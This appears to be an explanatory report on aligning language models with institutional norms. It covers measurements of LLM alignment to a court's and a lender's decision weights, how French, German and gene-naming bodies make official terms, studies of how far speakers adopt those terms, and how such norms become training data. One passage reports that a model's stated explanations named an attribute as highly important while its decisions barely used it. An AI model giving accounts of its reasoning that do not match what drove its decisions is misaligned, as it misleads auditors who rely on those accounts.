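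The ten models' scores ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to +0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 also scored above 0.8, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to zero. Neither price nor performance on general benchmarks predicted the ranking, so an organisation that chooses a model by price or benchmark performance is probably also choosing how evidence gets weighed without knowing it.

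Weller and Barkett then told the models about the court's policy. Before each case, the prompt described the features with high weights as strong indicators, those with medium weights as moderate and those with low weights as weak. Alignment rose for eight of the ten models, and the gain was statistically significant for three, which are the first three rows here:

| Model | Cosine before | Cosine after |
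|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 |

The researchers also showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself, but this worked less reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 0.755, while Grok 4.1 Fast, which had been close to the court, fell by 0.346.

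Models whose weights were closer to the court's also tended to reach the court's verdicts more often. Across all models and prompts, the correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy was 0.85. However, a model may reach the right verdict by relying on the wrong features, and a test of accuracy alone would not reveal this.

The weights only roughly describe how the court decides. The regression predicted the court's decisions with a score of 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the 45 features don't capture a good deal of the judges' reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the court, but it had also coded the features used in the comparison, which could have helped it. Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same without this advantage.

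Weller and Barkett calculated a summary of past decisions and gave the models that instead of Article 6 or the court's own statements of doctrine. The study is good evidence that some models can follow an institution's practice once somebody has put it into words. But the choice of prompt matters for codified norms, because the study did not test how well a model would do with the official text, or how far the court departs from that text.

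Where text and practice differ, which one a developer should follow depends on the institution. Courts make norms partly through their decisions, so a model that ignored those decisions would misunderstand the law. But if a public agency goes on writing *mail*, as Bourg-Broc suspected of Ubifrance, it fails to comply with the terminology commission's list of terms and does not amend it. Users can also read the published list and object to it, whereas no one has voted on a set of regression weights.

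### When the institution is unjust

An institution's practice can also be wrong, and a model that matches it will be wrong in the same way. Weller and Barkett ran their second study on the German Credit Dataset, released in 1994. It lists 20 attributes for each of 1,000 applicants for consumer credit, along with a rating of good or bad risk. Three of the attributes are now legally sensitive: age, foreign worker status, and a combined category for sex and marital status.

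The regression showed that the historical decisions relied on the category that includes sex (relative weight 0.16) and on foreign-worker status (0.13) about as much as on ordinary attributes such as housing (0.16) and length of employment (0.17). A model with a cosine of 1 would have reproduced these relative weights.

None of the five models they tested came near that. Before the researchers described the lender's policy, the cosines ranged from −0.25 to +0.06, and afterwards none exceeded +0.21. The description did change which attributes the models used. On average, the weight on the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on the loan's duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But the weight on the category that includes sex barely changed, from 0.08 to 0.07, and the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and rose in none. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from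 0.15 to 0.03.

Weller and Barkett consider it possible that safety training taught the models not to discriminate, but they cannot separate this from a general inability to adopt an unfamiliar policy. The models were also bad at the task, getting 44–54% of cases right on a balanced sample where guessing gives 50% and a simple regression reached 71.5%. A better test would use a task that models can do well and check whether they resist only the discriminatory parts of a policy.

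The models' explanations also failed to show which attributes drove their decisions. Claude labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases but gave it little weight when deciding. An auditor who relied on these labels would have wrongly concluded that the attribute strongly influenced Claude's decisions.

Defenders of institutional targets reply that the role-based argument never endorsed whatever an institution happens to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards standards that no stakeholder could reasonably reject, and a foreign worker could reasonably reject one that marks down foreign workers. The lender's pattern was also not a codified norm, and it came to light only when researchers fitted a regression. If the lender had published it as a rule, the people affected could have contested it from the day it appeared, although publication does not guarantee justice,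 since states have openly passed many discriminatory laws.

Training a model on individual preferences can also make it biased. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their choices will very likely cause harm. Some reward models have scored African American Language lower than mainstream English, which shows that bias can arise without a written rule.

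In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the more radical argument that society has to align institutions and AI systems with people's values at the same time, because even a model that perfectly serves its organisation will cause harm if the organisation has bad goals. The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is slow to put into practice. In the meantime, Weller and Barkett suggest using their measure to help bring a model closer to an institution's policy where that policy is legitimate. Where the policy is contested, they suggest using the measure to show what both the model and the institution are doing, without treating the institution as the target.

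A listener at Hadfield's talk raised a worry that these replies do not fully resolve. Institutions have always depended on people to carry out their decisions, and people can stall, refuse or revolt. AI systems that carry out decisions faithfully could remove that check. Hadfield answered that aligning AI with human institutions does not mean giving it a seat in them, and proposed that juries of ordinary citizens should help judge how models behave. Juries could restore some of that check, but they would review only a sample of cases, whereas clerks can quietly ignore a bad rule in their daily work.

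### Whether institutions reduce to preferences

The proposals described so far may still rely too much on the individualist view they oppose. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, argue that these proposals still treat the individual as the basic unit. Stanczak and colleagues model an institution as a bargain between a principal and an agent, and other researchers model social norms as punishments that individuals hand out. In Sarkar and Faik's view, such models leave out how institutions shape what people value.

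Sarkar and Faik use a theory from organisational studies called institutional logics. It distinguishes seven broad orders in society (family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation), each with its own standards for what makes a decision legitimate and who may make it. The French terminology commission gets its authority mainly from the state, while the committee that names human genes gets it mainly from a profession. Incentives could explain why a civil servant writes *courriel*, which is to avoid a reprimand, but not why the state considers vocabulary its business or how the civil servant came to regard *courriel* as good French.

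Developers also risk what Sarkar and Faik call a "hijacked" logic, in which an organisation uses the language of one order while deciding by another. A company that advertised its model's "official French" mainly to win government contracts might be an example. Their criticism does not show that incentive models give wrong predictions, and a developer can train on a list of terms without any theory of the state. The criticism matters more when a developer is deciding whether to trust the list, because that requires knowing what the institution was trying to achieve.

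Defenders of preferences can reply that people also have preferences about who should decide. Many want experts to set drug doses or a committee to name genes. If so, following the institution is just another way to satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to granting this when they discuss copyright. Most users might enjoy a model that copies protected stories, yet everyone could, on reflection, prefer a policy that gives copyright holders a veto.

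In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) offer a version of the idea that fits assistants well. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. A user who turns on a setting for official terminology has consented to such guidance. The Quebec speakers who endorsed official terms more often than they used them might welcome that setting.

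This answer is partly right, and it shows that respect for institutions need not override anyone's wishes. But it changes what a developer has to measure. Ordinary ratings don't show whom the rater would trust to decide. To find what people would prefer on reflection, the developer must also decide what counts as enough information and which influences distort a choice. Edelman and colleagues argue that those judgements cannot come from a ranking of preferences.

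People's preferences also do not determine how those preferences should be combined. Suppose three colleagues each rate two candidate words for their newsletter on a five-point scale. *Mail* gets 5, 5 and 1, and *courriel* gets 3, 3 and 3. Adding the ratings favours *mail*, by 11 to 9. A rule that protects the least satisfied person favours *courriel*, because its lowest rating is 3 and *mail*'s is 1. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) treats who has the authority to choose the rule as a separate question from what people prefer. The colleagues could vote on the rule, but they would then need a rule for counting that vote. Eventually they have to rely on a procedure they already accept, and an accepted procedure for settling disputes is an institution in Hadfield's sense.

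For most uses of *courriel*, the two views recommend the same thing. A private user who dislikes the word may write *mail*, because the user prefers it and the French norm allows it. The views differ when a norm binds someone who objects to it, such as a civil servant who must write *courriel* but would rather not. A defender of preferences can still justify the official term, but only by deciding that the preferences of the ministry or the public outweigh the writer's. On the institutional view, the ministry's rule is itself a reason to use the term.

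## How academies and terminology boards make a norm

A developer who wants to align a model to an official norm needs to know what evidence the institution used and where it meant the norm to apply. Institutions differ a good deal on both. France's terminology commission tries to name things before an English word takes hold, while the German spelling council watches what people write and then adjusts the rules.

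### From a gap in French to the official gazette

French addiction specialists had the borrowed word "chemsex" for sex under the influence of drugs, but no official French term. The creation of its replacement, *sexualité sous drogues*, shows how the French procedure works.

The work starts in 19 expert groups in the ministries, each covering a field such as health, sport or nuclear energy. The groups have nearly 400 members in total, most of them volunteers, according to DGLFLF's report on 2024. The law group includes magistrates, a criminologist, a colonel of the gendarmerie and an accountant. The Académie française has a seat in every group.

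Members look out for new concepts that have only an English name. Ministries and the public also send in requests, and in 2024 the public left 270 suggestions in an online box. The commission published 62 concepts that year that had been suggested through the box. The groups also drop words they expect to fade. The international relations experts, for example, did not pursue "heavy metal diplomacy" because they found that it was rare and that specialists did not know it.

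The group then drafts a definition and a term. Two university teams can supply existing definitions, examples of use, and dated counts of how often the candidate French and English terms occur. Language offices in Canada, Quebec, Belgium and Switzerland may also comment. For "chemsex", the experts first proposed *sexualité chimique*.

Next, the draft goes to the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, which has 19 members. Six have seats because of another post they hold, among them the permanent secretary of the Académie française. The culture minister appoints twelve more and the prime minister names the president. The appointees profiled in DGLFLF's *Commission d’enrichissement de la langue française* include a novelist, a former ambassador, an atmospheric physicist and an advertising strategist. Few of them will know the draft's field, which is deliberate because they are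 meant to read each definition as an ordinary reader would.

The commission sends the terms it adopts to the Académie française for an opinion. In one case, the Académie found *sexualité chimique* too broad and suggested *sexualité sous drogue*, abbreviated SSD. The experts agreed but made "drugs" plural. After such an exchange, the commission re-examines the term and consults the Académie again. It cannot publish a new term without the Académie's agreement, though four months of silence count as consent. The minister responsible for the field then has one month to object, with reasons. If the minister doesn't object, the commission publishes the term in the *Journal officiel*.

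In 2024 the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française published 228 terms in this way, along with three broader recommendations on usage. It had published 300 the year before, according to its *Rapport annuel 2023*. On average, the commission published a list seven and a half months after receiving it, compared with twelve months in 2021.

The experts want to keep foreign terms from settling into use, so they have reason to decide quickly, often when there is little French usage to consult. Coverage also depends on who volunteers. DGLFLF reports that the computing and telecommunications groups have too few qualified members, yet the computing group produced 14 official terms in 2024, when artificial intelligence was one of its main subjects.

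### Who has to use an official term

A 1996 decree imposes the duty on French public servants and covers decrees, circulars, letters and other documents from the state's services and public establishments. A 1994 language law extends the duty to public bodies' contracts and brand names. Discussions with the economics experts led the tourism administration to rename its "Travel tech" programme "France Tourisme Tech", and the commission published *technologie touristique*.

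The decree requires officials to use the published term instead of an equivalent in a foreign language. A ministry therefore may not write "chemsex", but the decree does not clearly forbid *sexualité chimique*, which is also French. It sets no penalty. The commission monitors how the administration uses the terms, and a senior official in each ministry reports on this every January.

In 1994, Parliament tried to impose official terms on private people too, but the Constitutional Council struck down those provisions because they violated freedom of expression. The state can only encourage them to use the terms. The education ministry reprints the lists in its bulletin, and DGLFLF publicises new terms, once with a mock recipe for *crêpe stellaire*, the official name for a star that a black hole has flattened.

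### German spelling and human genes

The Council for German Orthography was founded in 2004 after years of public quarrels over a spelling reform. It has 41 members, with 18 from Germany, nine each from Austria and Switzerland, and the rest mostly from smaller German-speaking areas. Its members include linguists, dictionary editors, teachers, publishers and journalists.

The council's main evidence is a large collection of published texts, in which it counts how often writers use each spelling. It can propose removing a permitted variant that hardly ever appears, or wait when a new practice is spreading but has not settled. In 2021, for example, some writers were inserting an asterisk into nouns to include all genders, and the council declined to add this to the rules but kept observing its use. The rules, which pupils lose marks for breaking, change only when the state authorities approve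 the council's proposals. In Germany, this is chiefly the responsibility of the conference of education ministers.

Newspapers have editors and use spellcheckers that apply the official spelling, so a count of newspaper text partly measures compliance with earlier decisions. Unedited writing would better show how people write when nobody corrects them, but it also contains more mistakes, and the council would have to decide which deviations are mistakes and which are new usage.

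The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee works on a smaller scale, with a team of specialist curators and outside scientists who advise on particular gene families. A researcher who has identified a gene can ask for a symbol in confidence before publishing. The curators compare the gene's sequence with known genes, check which names already appear in papers and in databases for other species, and consult people who work on the gene. They then approve the symbol without referring it to a minister or an academy. Each symbol must be unique and normally consists of capital letters and numerals.

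| | French commission | German spelling council | Gene committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | Office-holders and appointed laypeople, with expert groups below them | Linguists, dictionary editors, teachers, publishers, journalists | Specialist curators with scientific advisers |
| Main evidence | Expert opinion, documentary files, counts of competing terms | Counts of spellings in text collections | Gene sequences, published names, researchers' views |
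| Who approves | The Académie, unless it stays silent; a minister may object | State authorities in each country | The committee itself |
| What happens to people who ignore it | No penalty in the decree; internal reporting for state services | Lost marks at school; nothing for private writers | Journals may ask for a correction |

The gene committee consults many of the people who will later use the name. The French groups do the same in some fields, such as sport, where the experts bring in each sport's national federation and players when they choose its terms. Consulting users is harder for a word like *courriel*, which almost everybody needs.

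### Asking speakers for words

Quebec's language office invited ordinary speakers to propose terms through its project *En bons termes*. It also runs a school contest, and in October it opened the eighth edition, which asks secondary-school French classes to coin words for a set of concepts by February 2027 (OQLF, 2026). *Instavidéaste*, a word from an earlier edition built on the French for "video maker", entered several dictionaries this year.

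Such projects give the office more words to choose from, but the office still decides. The same is true of France's suggestion box, where DGLFLF rejects proposals that name nothing new or that belong to everyday language, such as *enfancer*, an invented verb meaning to talk about one's childhood with family and friends.

The people who take part may not be typical speakers either. Of 250 users who answered a 2024 survey about FranceTerme, the French commission's public database, 83% had a higher-education qualification and half were between 45 and 65. School classes do bring in younger speakers, who probably use words like *instavidéaste* more than members of a terminology board do.

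### The norm as data

A finished French norm is a structured record. The commission's guide for its experts uses *radio-identifiant*, an electronic tag that transmits information by radio, as a model. The entry contains:

- the main term, its gender and its abbreviation, RID
- the field, which is telecommunications, and the subfield, radiocommunications
- a synonym, *radio-étiquette*
- a one-sentence definition that a writer could substitute for the term
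- a note with further information
- related terms and the English equivalents, including "RFID tag"
- a warning that the entry cancels and replaces an earlier one for *étiquette radio*, with a space for the earlier entry's date

The note often contains the most useful guidance. It may mention other words for the concept and mark them as discouraged or prohibited, and it sometimes includes practical advice. In *Ne dites plus meme coin, mais cyberjeton mème*, Lausson (2026) reported that the *Journal officiel* gave *jeton mème* in September 2026 as the French for "meme coin", a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, and that the entry included a warning that such coins lend themselves to fraud.

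Quebec's term database marks terms as preferred, suitable only in certain contexts, or discouraged. The gene committee's records list each gene's approved symbol, any previous symbols, and any aliases people use for it. The committee also gives each gene a permanent number, so programs can track it even if its symbol changes.

A developer in a hurry might reduce the French records to two columns, with English words on the left and official French terms on the right. The result would be easy to train on, but it would lose distinctions that affect how a model should behave:

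| Distinction | Example | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory or recommended | *Technologie touristique* must replace "travel tech" in a ministry's circular, but is optional in a travel agency's | The model corrects the agency |
| Tolerated variant | The commission prefers *client potentiel* but accepts *prospect* | The model treats *prospect* as an error |
| Discouraged form | The commission advises against *approche programme*, a term in education, and prefers *approche curriculaire* | The model sees French words and assumes they are fine |
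| Scope | "Prompt" is *invite* on a command line and *instruction générative* when a person addresses a generative AI system | The model uses one term for both |
| Date | *Mêlée spontanée* has replaced *mêlée ouverte* as the main term in rugby, and the older one remains a synonym | The model prefers the old term, or rejects it altogether |

The first distinction comes from the decree, which applies to the whole list, and does not appear in the individual entries. A developer who copied every field of every record would therefore still not know who has to follow the list.

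Some of the commission's advice does not fit in a two-column list. In 2011 it considered the borrowed word *flyer* and chose not to recommend a single replacement. It reminded writers that French already has *dépliant* for a folded leaflet, *tract* for a political one, *prospectus* for an advertisement and several others, and told them to choose the one that fits. In 2024 it gave similar advice on "mix" and "ranking". A model can follow this advice only if it infers what the writer means, and a developer who picked one French word for each English one would train it to ignore that meaning.

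### When the criteria conflict

The French commission judges a term by five criteria: whether French needs it, whether it is relevant, whether it makes the concept clear, whether it is consistent with earlier official terms, and whether it fits French word formation and syntax. Existing usage is not a criterion, but the experts see usage counts and sometimes defer to them. For "greening", the experts had proposed *environnementalisation* and mentioned *verdissement* only in a note. The commission's working group suggested swapping the two because *verdissement* was already common and easier to understand.

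The criteria conflicted in the case of "wokisme". The word was already widespread in French, and the *Petit Larousse* had included it in its 2023 edition. In February 2024 the commission prohibited it as an adapted English borrowing and recommended *culture de la déconstruction* or *culture de l'éveil*. DGLFLF defends the first term by citing the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea of deconstruction and the many French speakers who already used *déconstruction* in this sense.

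The commission's choice of term is not very clear. Readers who know Derrida may follow the allusion, but others could easily miss it, and the commission published *déconstruction* as a building term in the same year. The Académie had helped write the official definition and given a favourable opinion, yet the entries for *woke* and *wokisme* in the last volume of its own dictionary, published at the end of 2024, do not mention the recommended French term.

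The two decisions are compatible, since the list is for what the state's staff write, while a dictionary also has to cover words that readers will meet. But a developer who looked for "the French standard" would find a different answer in each. The terminology list is the right source for a ministry's circular, while the dictionary is more useful for a private user who asks what *wokisme* means. A model that refused to use the word in its answer to that user would be unhelpful.

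Boards in different countries can also weigh the same considerations differently. For "dark kitchen", a restaurant that only delivers, the French commission chose *traiteur tout en ligne*, roughly an all-online caterer. Quebec chose *cuisine fantôme*, which keeps the image in the English "ghost kitchen", and Canada's federal translation bureau lists *restaurant virtuel*. The French term explains the most, and the Quebec one is shorter and more vivid. France's 2024 lists and Quebec's database shared at least one term for only 38% of the concepts that appeared in both.

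Usage and fit with the language also conflict in German spelling. The 1996 reform allowed *Ketschup*, which suits German spelling rules better than *Ketchup* does. Hardly anybody wrote it, and it was removed from the official word list in 2017. The council gave more weight to usage, which it could do because it had years of text to count. A French expert group choosing a name for something new has no such record of usage.

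Even the gene committee, which has little interest in purity, has to choose between consistent names and familiar ones. Four related human genes could have had the symbols ERBB1 to ERBB4. The last three do, but the approved symbol for the first is EGFR, which researchers widely use. Doctors who treat breast cancer usually call the second gene HER2, which the committee lists only as an alias of ERBB2. A model that writes HER2 in a letter to a patient is using the name the patient has probably heard in the clinic, but it should write ERBB2 in a table of genes for a database.

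## How far speakers follow official norms

In 2013 France's official term for a computer display was *console de visualisation*. Saint (2013), in *L’impact sur l’usage des recommandations officielles de la France et du Québec*, looked for it on the French websites of companies such as Apple and Dell and never found it. The sites used the ordinary French words *écran* or *moniteur* instead, so competition from English does not explain the official term's absence.

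### Measuring uptake

The uptake of an official term is the share of occasions on which people use it when they express the concept:

uptake = uses of the official term / uses of all terms for the concept

*Methodology for the design of a standard research protocol for measuring terminology* (2003), by the terminologist Jean Quirion, describes a standard way to measure how far speakers adopt official terms. The researcher picks a field, lists its concepts, and searches term banks and dictionaries for every competing name, French or foreign. The researcher then collects texts from institutions, such as companies, schools and newspapers, that match the study's subject, place, period and language. Quirion prefers institutions because he accepts the view that their language shapes everyone else's. *La terminologie de référence au service de la langue française au Québec* (Saint, 2013) gives an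 invented example in which a collection contains the official *annonce publicitaire* 60 times, *publicité* 15 times and "advertisement" 5 times. The uptake of the official term is its share of all 80 uses, 60/80, or 0.75.

Planchon (2019), in *Avec ou sans équivalent*, searched 330 million words from four French and Quebec dailies and found that English loans with a French equivalent made up 0.28% of the text. The newspapers therefore used little avoidable English, but this percentage doesn't measure how often they chose the French term over the English one. A newspaper that wrote *mail* every time it mentioned email would barely change the percentage, even though its uptake of *courriel* would be zero.

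An uptake figure can also rest on very little evidence. A 95% interval shows the uncertainty, because the method behind it captures the true value in about 95% of samples. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the uptake, n is the number of uses of all the terms, and z is 1.96. The first two rows below are invented, and the others use Saint's counts from company websites:

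| Term | Official uses | Uptake | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, small sample | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.21–0.94 |
| Invented, large sample | 400 of 600 | 0.67 | 0.63–0.70 |
| *Pavé tactile* (touchpad), France | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.40–0.89 |
| *Pavé tactile*, Quebec | 26 of 27 | 0.96 | 0.82–0.99 |
| *Connecté* (online), Quebec | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.21–1.00 |

Saint classed *connecté* as fully established, but a single use shows almost nothing about how widely speakers have adopted a word. Small counts are common in this research. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2018), English words that dictionaries had not accepted typically appeared fewer than three times each in one year of the newspaper *Libération*.

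Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every use as a separate decision, even though a translator who writes *souris* (mouse) twenty times in one catalogue chose the word only once.

### Official terms in French books

Researchers cannot tell from a single uptake figure whether the institution caused the uptake, because they also need to know what people wrote before the recommendation. In *Googling Toubon*, Berthele (2015) took 801 pairs of official French terms and their foreign equivalents from the French commission's brochures on sport and telecommunications. He counted both terms in the French part of Google Books for each year from 1950 to 2008.

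Most pairs were unusable because one or both terms did not appear. Neither term appeared for 350 pairs, only the French term appeared for 173, and only the English term appeared for 97. That left 181 pairs, 30 from sport and 151 from telecommunications.

For each pair, Berthele calculated the odds of meeting the French term, adding 0.5 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. Until the mid-1970s, *logiciel* was often no more common than "software", but by the end of the period it was about 125 times as common, an uptake of over 99%. *Numériseur* went the other way, and "scanner" became about 175 times as common. *Dopage* became more common relative to "doping", while the balance between *parrainer* and "sponsor" stayed roughly the same. Usage did not change sharply after the recommendation in any of the pairs that Berthele discusses in detail; either the trend had already begun or there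 was no trend.

He then fitted a statistical model to all the pairs together, allowing each pair its own starting level and its own trends. The model estimated how the odds of the French term changed over time across pairs, and whether that trend changed once the commission had issued its recommendation. Over the whole period, usage drifted towards English (−0.194, p < 0.001). The estimated change after a recommendation slightly favoured French (0.080), with a standard error of 0.153 and a p-value of 0.603. Berthele therefore detected no effect of the recommendations, although he could have missed a modest one.

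Some of the drift towards English comes from the way he had to count. The official term for spamming was *arrosage*, which already meant watering. Suppose French books use *arrosage* in that older sense 1,000 times a year. Before spam exists, the count is 1,000 for *arrosage* and 0 for "spamming". Later, books also mention spam 50 times a year, calling it *arrosage* 10 times and "spamming" 40 times. The count is now 1,010 to 40, which looks like a steep fall for the French word, although no one has stopped using it. The count also puts uptake of the official term at 96%, when only 20% of the mentions of spam use it.

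Berthele removed the worst cases, such as *dehors* for "out" in football, but acknowledged that the problem remained for others, including *concentrateur* for "hub". Only a search that accounts for each word's context could fix it.

Leaving out the one-sided pairs may also have affected the result. The 173 pairs with only a French term could include the commission's most complete successes. But Berthele suspects that French speakers never borrowed the brochure's English term in some of these pairs. For instance, the brochure gives "cache memory" as the English term for *antémémoire*, but people said *mémoire cache*.

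The data also often cover only a short period after a recommendation. *Parrainage* became the official term for sponsorship in 2000, eight years before the data end, and some books published in those years were written earlier. Girard and colleagues add that the collection mixes books from all French-speaking countries, so books from France could mask a term's success in Quebec.

Berthele's study is good evidence that recommendations did not turn French books away from English terms in these two fields, but much weaker evidence about any single term. Berthele mentions Icelandic as a case where a state body may have changed usage, but he gives no figures and leaves open what such a policy needs to succeed.

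### Newspapers and tweets

Language changes faster in newspapers than in books. In *Prescribing French*, Zsombok (2020) tracked 54 official terms from computing, entertainment and telecommunications in French newspapers from 2000 to 2017. For each term, he compared the probability that a newspaper would use it three years before the recommendation and three years after. He found that recommendations were effective only when the term was already in use.

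Even this may give the commission too much credit. If a term rises from 10% to 30% before its recommendation and from 30% to 50% afterwards, it might have reached 50% without the recommendation. If a commission picks words people already like, as the French one did with *verdissement* for "greening", its terms will be widely used whether or not speakers read its recommendations in the *Journal officiel*.

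Conservative newspapers used more of the official terms, while papers specialising in technology, which write the most about new devices, used fewer.

In *Dynamics of prescriptivism and lexical borrowings in Contemporary French* (2020), Zsombok found the same dependence on existing use in tweets from 2010 to 2016. He also analysed reactions to official terms. Users in Quebec were more in favour of prescribing words and tended to see the policy as a success, while users in France tended to see it as a failure. Zsombok relates this partly to the position of English, which is a prestigious foreign language in France but many people's native language in Quebec.

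### France and Quebec compared

Saint's study of computer companies is the most direct comparison of the two policies. She chose 15 concepts, such as the mouse and the touch screen, and searched pages from seven multinationals that had separate French and Canadian French sites. Official terms accounted for 51% of the uses in France and 77% in Quebec. Competing English terms appeared only 5 times in France and once in Quebec.

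Saint attributes the difference mainly to Quebec's stricter language law, and also to the notes in its term database that explain why a term is preferable. But her own counts allow another explanation. All 91 uses of unofficial French terms on the French sites were for a single concept, the display, where France had chosen *console de visualisation* and Quebec had chosen *écran*. The comparison looks quite different when that concept counts for less:

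| Method | France | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| All uses together, as Saint reports them | 0.51 (99 of 195) | 0.77 (206 of 266) |
| Average of the concepts' separate uptakes | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| All uses except those for the display | 0.95 (99 of 104) | 0.93 (147 of 158) |

On this evidence, much of Quebec's lead came from choosing a word that was already common as its official term, so the lead doesn't show much about how closely its translators followed official norms.

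Other decisions affect the result in the opposite direction. The French sites wrote *scanner* 25 times, but Saint dropped the word from her list because her sources gave it as both French and English. Including it as a rival would lower France's figure in the last row to 0.77. Counting product names like "Touch Mouse" as rivals would also lower the uptake of *souris*, from 1 on both sets of sites to 0.62 in France and 0.64 in Quebec. Saint warns that her collections are small, at about 14,000 words each, and come from a single week.

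Newspapers provide stronger evidence of a difference. Vincent found that the Quebec press hardly uses any alternative to *courriel*. In Planchon's data, English loans with a French equivalent became less frequent in the two Quebec dailies between 2000 and 2015.

Quebec has had less success with new terms. Saint cites earlier surveys in fields including fisheries, education and transport, which found that barely 30% of newly official terms became established. Girard and colleagues report that Quirion concluded Quebec's transport vocabulary was entirely French. These findings are compatible because a writer can avoid the English word by using a French word other than the official one. On the Quebec sites, too, the words used in place of unused official terms were all French.

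### What Quebecers say about official terms

Edited text may make Quebec speakers look more compliant than they are. In Girard and colleagues' picture task, the 32 speakers named the concept without help 132 times. They used a term the OQLF proposes in 12% of these cases, an English term in 58% and another French wording in 21%. They gave two answers in the rest. One speaker said children were eating *popsicles*, paused, and corrected this to *sucettes glacées*, the official term.

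The speakers' opinions were much more favourable. When asked whether the official term should replace the English one, they said yes in 48% of cases and no in 30%. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the 20 concepts partly by intuition. Still, the same people gave both sets of answers, so the gap is not simply a difference between two groups.

Support for the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF) is stronger still. In spring 2004 the office surveyed 2,200 Quebecers by telephone for the study that became Maurais (2008), *Les Québécois et la norme*. According to Girard and colleagues, 84% said it was the office's job to settle which word is preferable when several compete. In the Montreal and Quebec City regions, 60% of respondents wanted to remove English words from Quebec French. The share was 38% among those aged 18 to 34 and 71% among those aged 55 and over.

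People who want somebody to decide on usage may still dislike the decision. Girard and colleagues report that when the OQLF proposed *cuisinomane* for "foodie", 36% of the comments that Saint collected on Twitter were negative and 24% were positive. In their own interviews, nobody favoured replacing "selfie" with *égoportrait*.

### Why some terms succeed

The four main official terms that speakers produced unprompted in the picture task, including *courriel* and *texto*, were among the seven that nobody opposed. People may adopt the words they like, but Girard and colleagues point out that people could equally like these words because they already hear them. To find out which, researchers would have to record attitudes when a term is new and then follow its use.

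Competition from other French terms seems to make it harder for an official term to catch on. In Saint's lists, the well-established terms had at most six French competitors, while *écran* had 19 and *prêt à l'emploi*, for "plug and play", had 10. She suggests that a long list of options leaves writers unsure which to choose. But people may also coin more alternatives when they dislike the official term, so the number of rivals could be a result of failure as well as a cause.

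Official terms also take time to spread, and Saint cites Quirion's estimate that a term needs at least seven years to become unavoidable. Girard and colleagues review older research that links adoption to a term's length, complexity and fit with Quebec's own standard. *Console de visualisation* is long, and its rival *écran* was already familiar.

Berthele puts more weight on why people borrow words. English has economic and scientific prestige, and publishing a list doesn't change that. He suggests that French purism may mainly symbolize a language that doesn't need to borrow. If so, its supporters wouldn't mind much if few people used the listed words, but it would matter to a developer who took the list as a description of good current French.

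### What low uptake means for a model

Official forms are often rare in a model's training text, even if the people who must use them do so. Suppose civil servants use an official term 90% of the time and everyone else uses it 10% of the time. If civil servants wrote 2% of the passages that mention the concept, the uptake in the whole collection is:

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116

The model would encounter the official term in about 12% of cases, although ministries normally use it. Unless the texts make their origin clear, the model will tend to treat the term as unusual everywhere.

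How often official terms appear in a collection of text also depends on its mix of sources. A collection with many technology sites will probably contain fewer official terms than one with many conservative newspapers, and transcribed speech could contain fewer still. A figure for "French usage" therefore means little to a developer who does not know where the text came from.

Even an accurate figure can be read in two ways. On the first reading, low uptake is evidence against the norm itself, because speakers had the chance to use the term and found something better, as the translators of the computer sites apparently did with *écran*. Poor publicity is a less convincing explanation for translators, since looking up terms is part of their job. Zsombok's finding that recommendations work when they follow existing use also supports this reading, because it suggests that speakers mostly decide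 for themselves. A model that insisted on *console de visualisation* would give readers a phrase that even professionals avoid.

On the second reading, low uptake shows only that a term was poorly publicized. People cannot choose a word they have never encountered, and most never open a terminology database. One of Girard and colleagues' speakers used "selfie", wondered aloud what the French word was, and then guessed *égoportrait*. If many people would accept a term once they heard it, its absence from the training text is a poor reason for a model to avoid it. A widely used assistant could even make the term better known.

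Uptake alone does not show which of these readings is right, because it is close to zero both for a term that everyone has rejected and for a term that nobody knows. Researchers would first have to ask people whether they recognise the term, and then measure how often those who recognise it choose it. Habit complicates even this test, because the speaker who said *popsicles* knew *sucettes glacées* and evidently thought it the better answer, but the English word came out first.

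## Turning a codified norm into training data, rewards and constraints

A developer can train an official norm into a model, so that it writes *courriel* unprompted, or teach the model to follow whatever list of terms comes with a request. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly in machine translation, where clients often supply a glossary of required translations. Few of these glossaries come from a language academy, but the engineering is much the same.

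### From official entries to training examples

The developer first turns the official source into entries that a program can use. An entry for *courriel* needs the accepted forms and their plurals, the English words they replace, the date and the status. It also needs a field for exceptions, such as quotations. The developer has to fill in some of this by hand, since the French entries don't state who must comply.

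The next step is to get sentences that use the terms. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) describe two ways to do this for SalamandraTA, a translation model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. First, they gave medical terms to an open model, Gemma 4, and had it write a text in two languages using them. Second, they had Gemma extract matching terms from existing translations of medical documents. For *courriel*, the first method would mean generating ministry letters about email, and the second would mean searching real ones. Real documents are probably the safer source, but very few would contain a term introduced last month.

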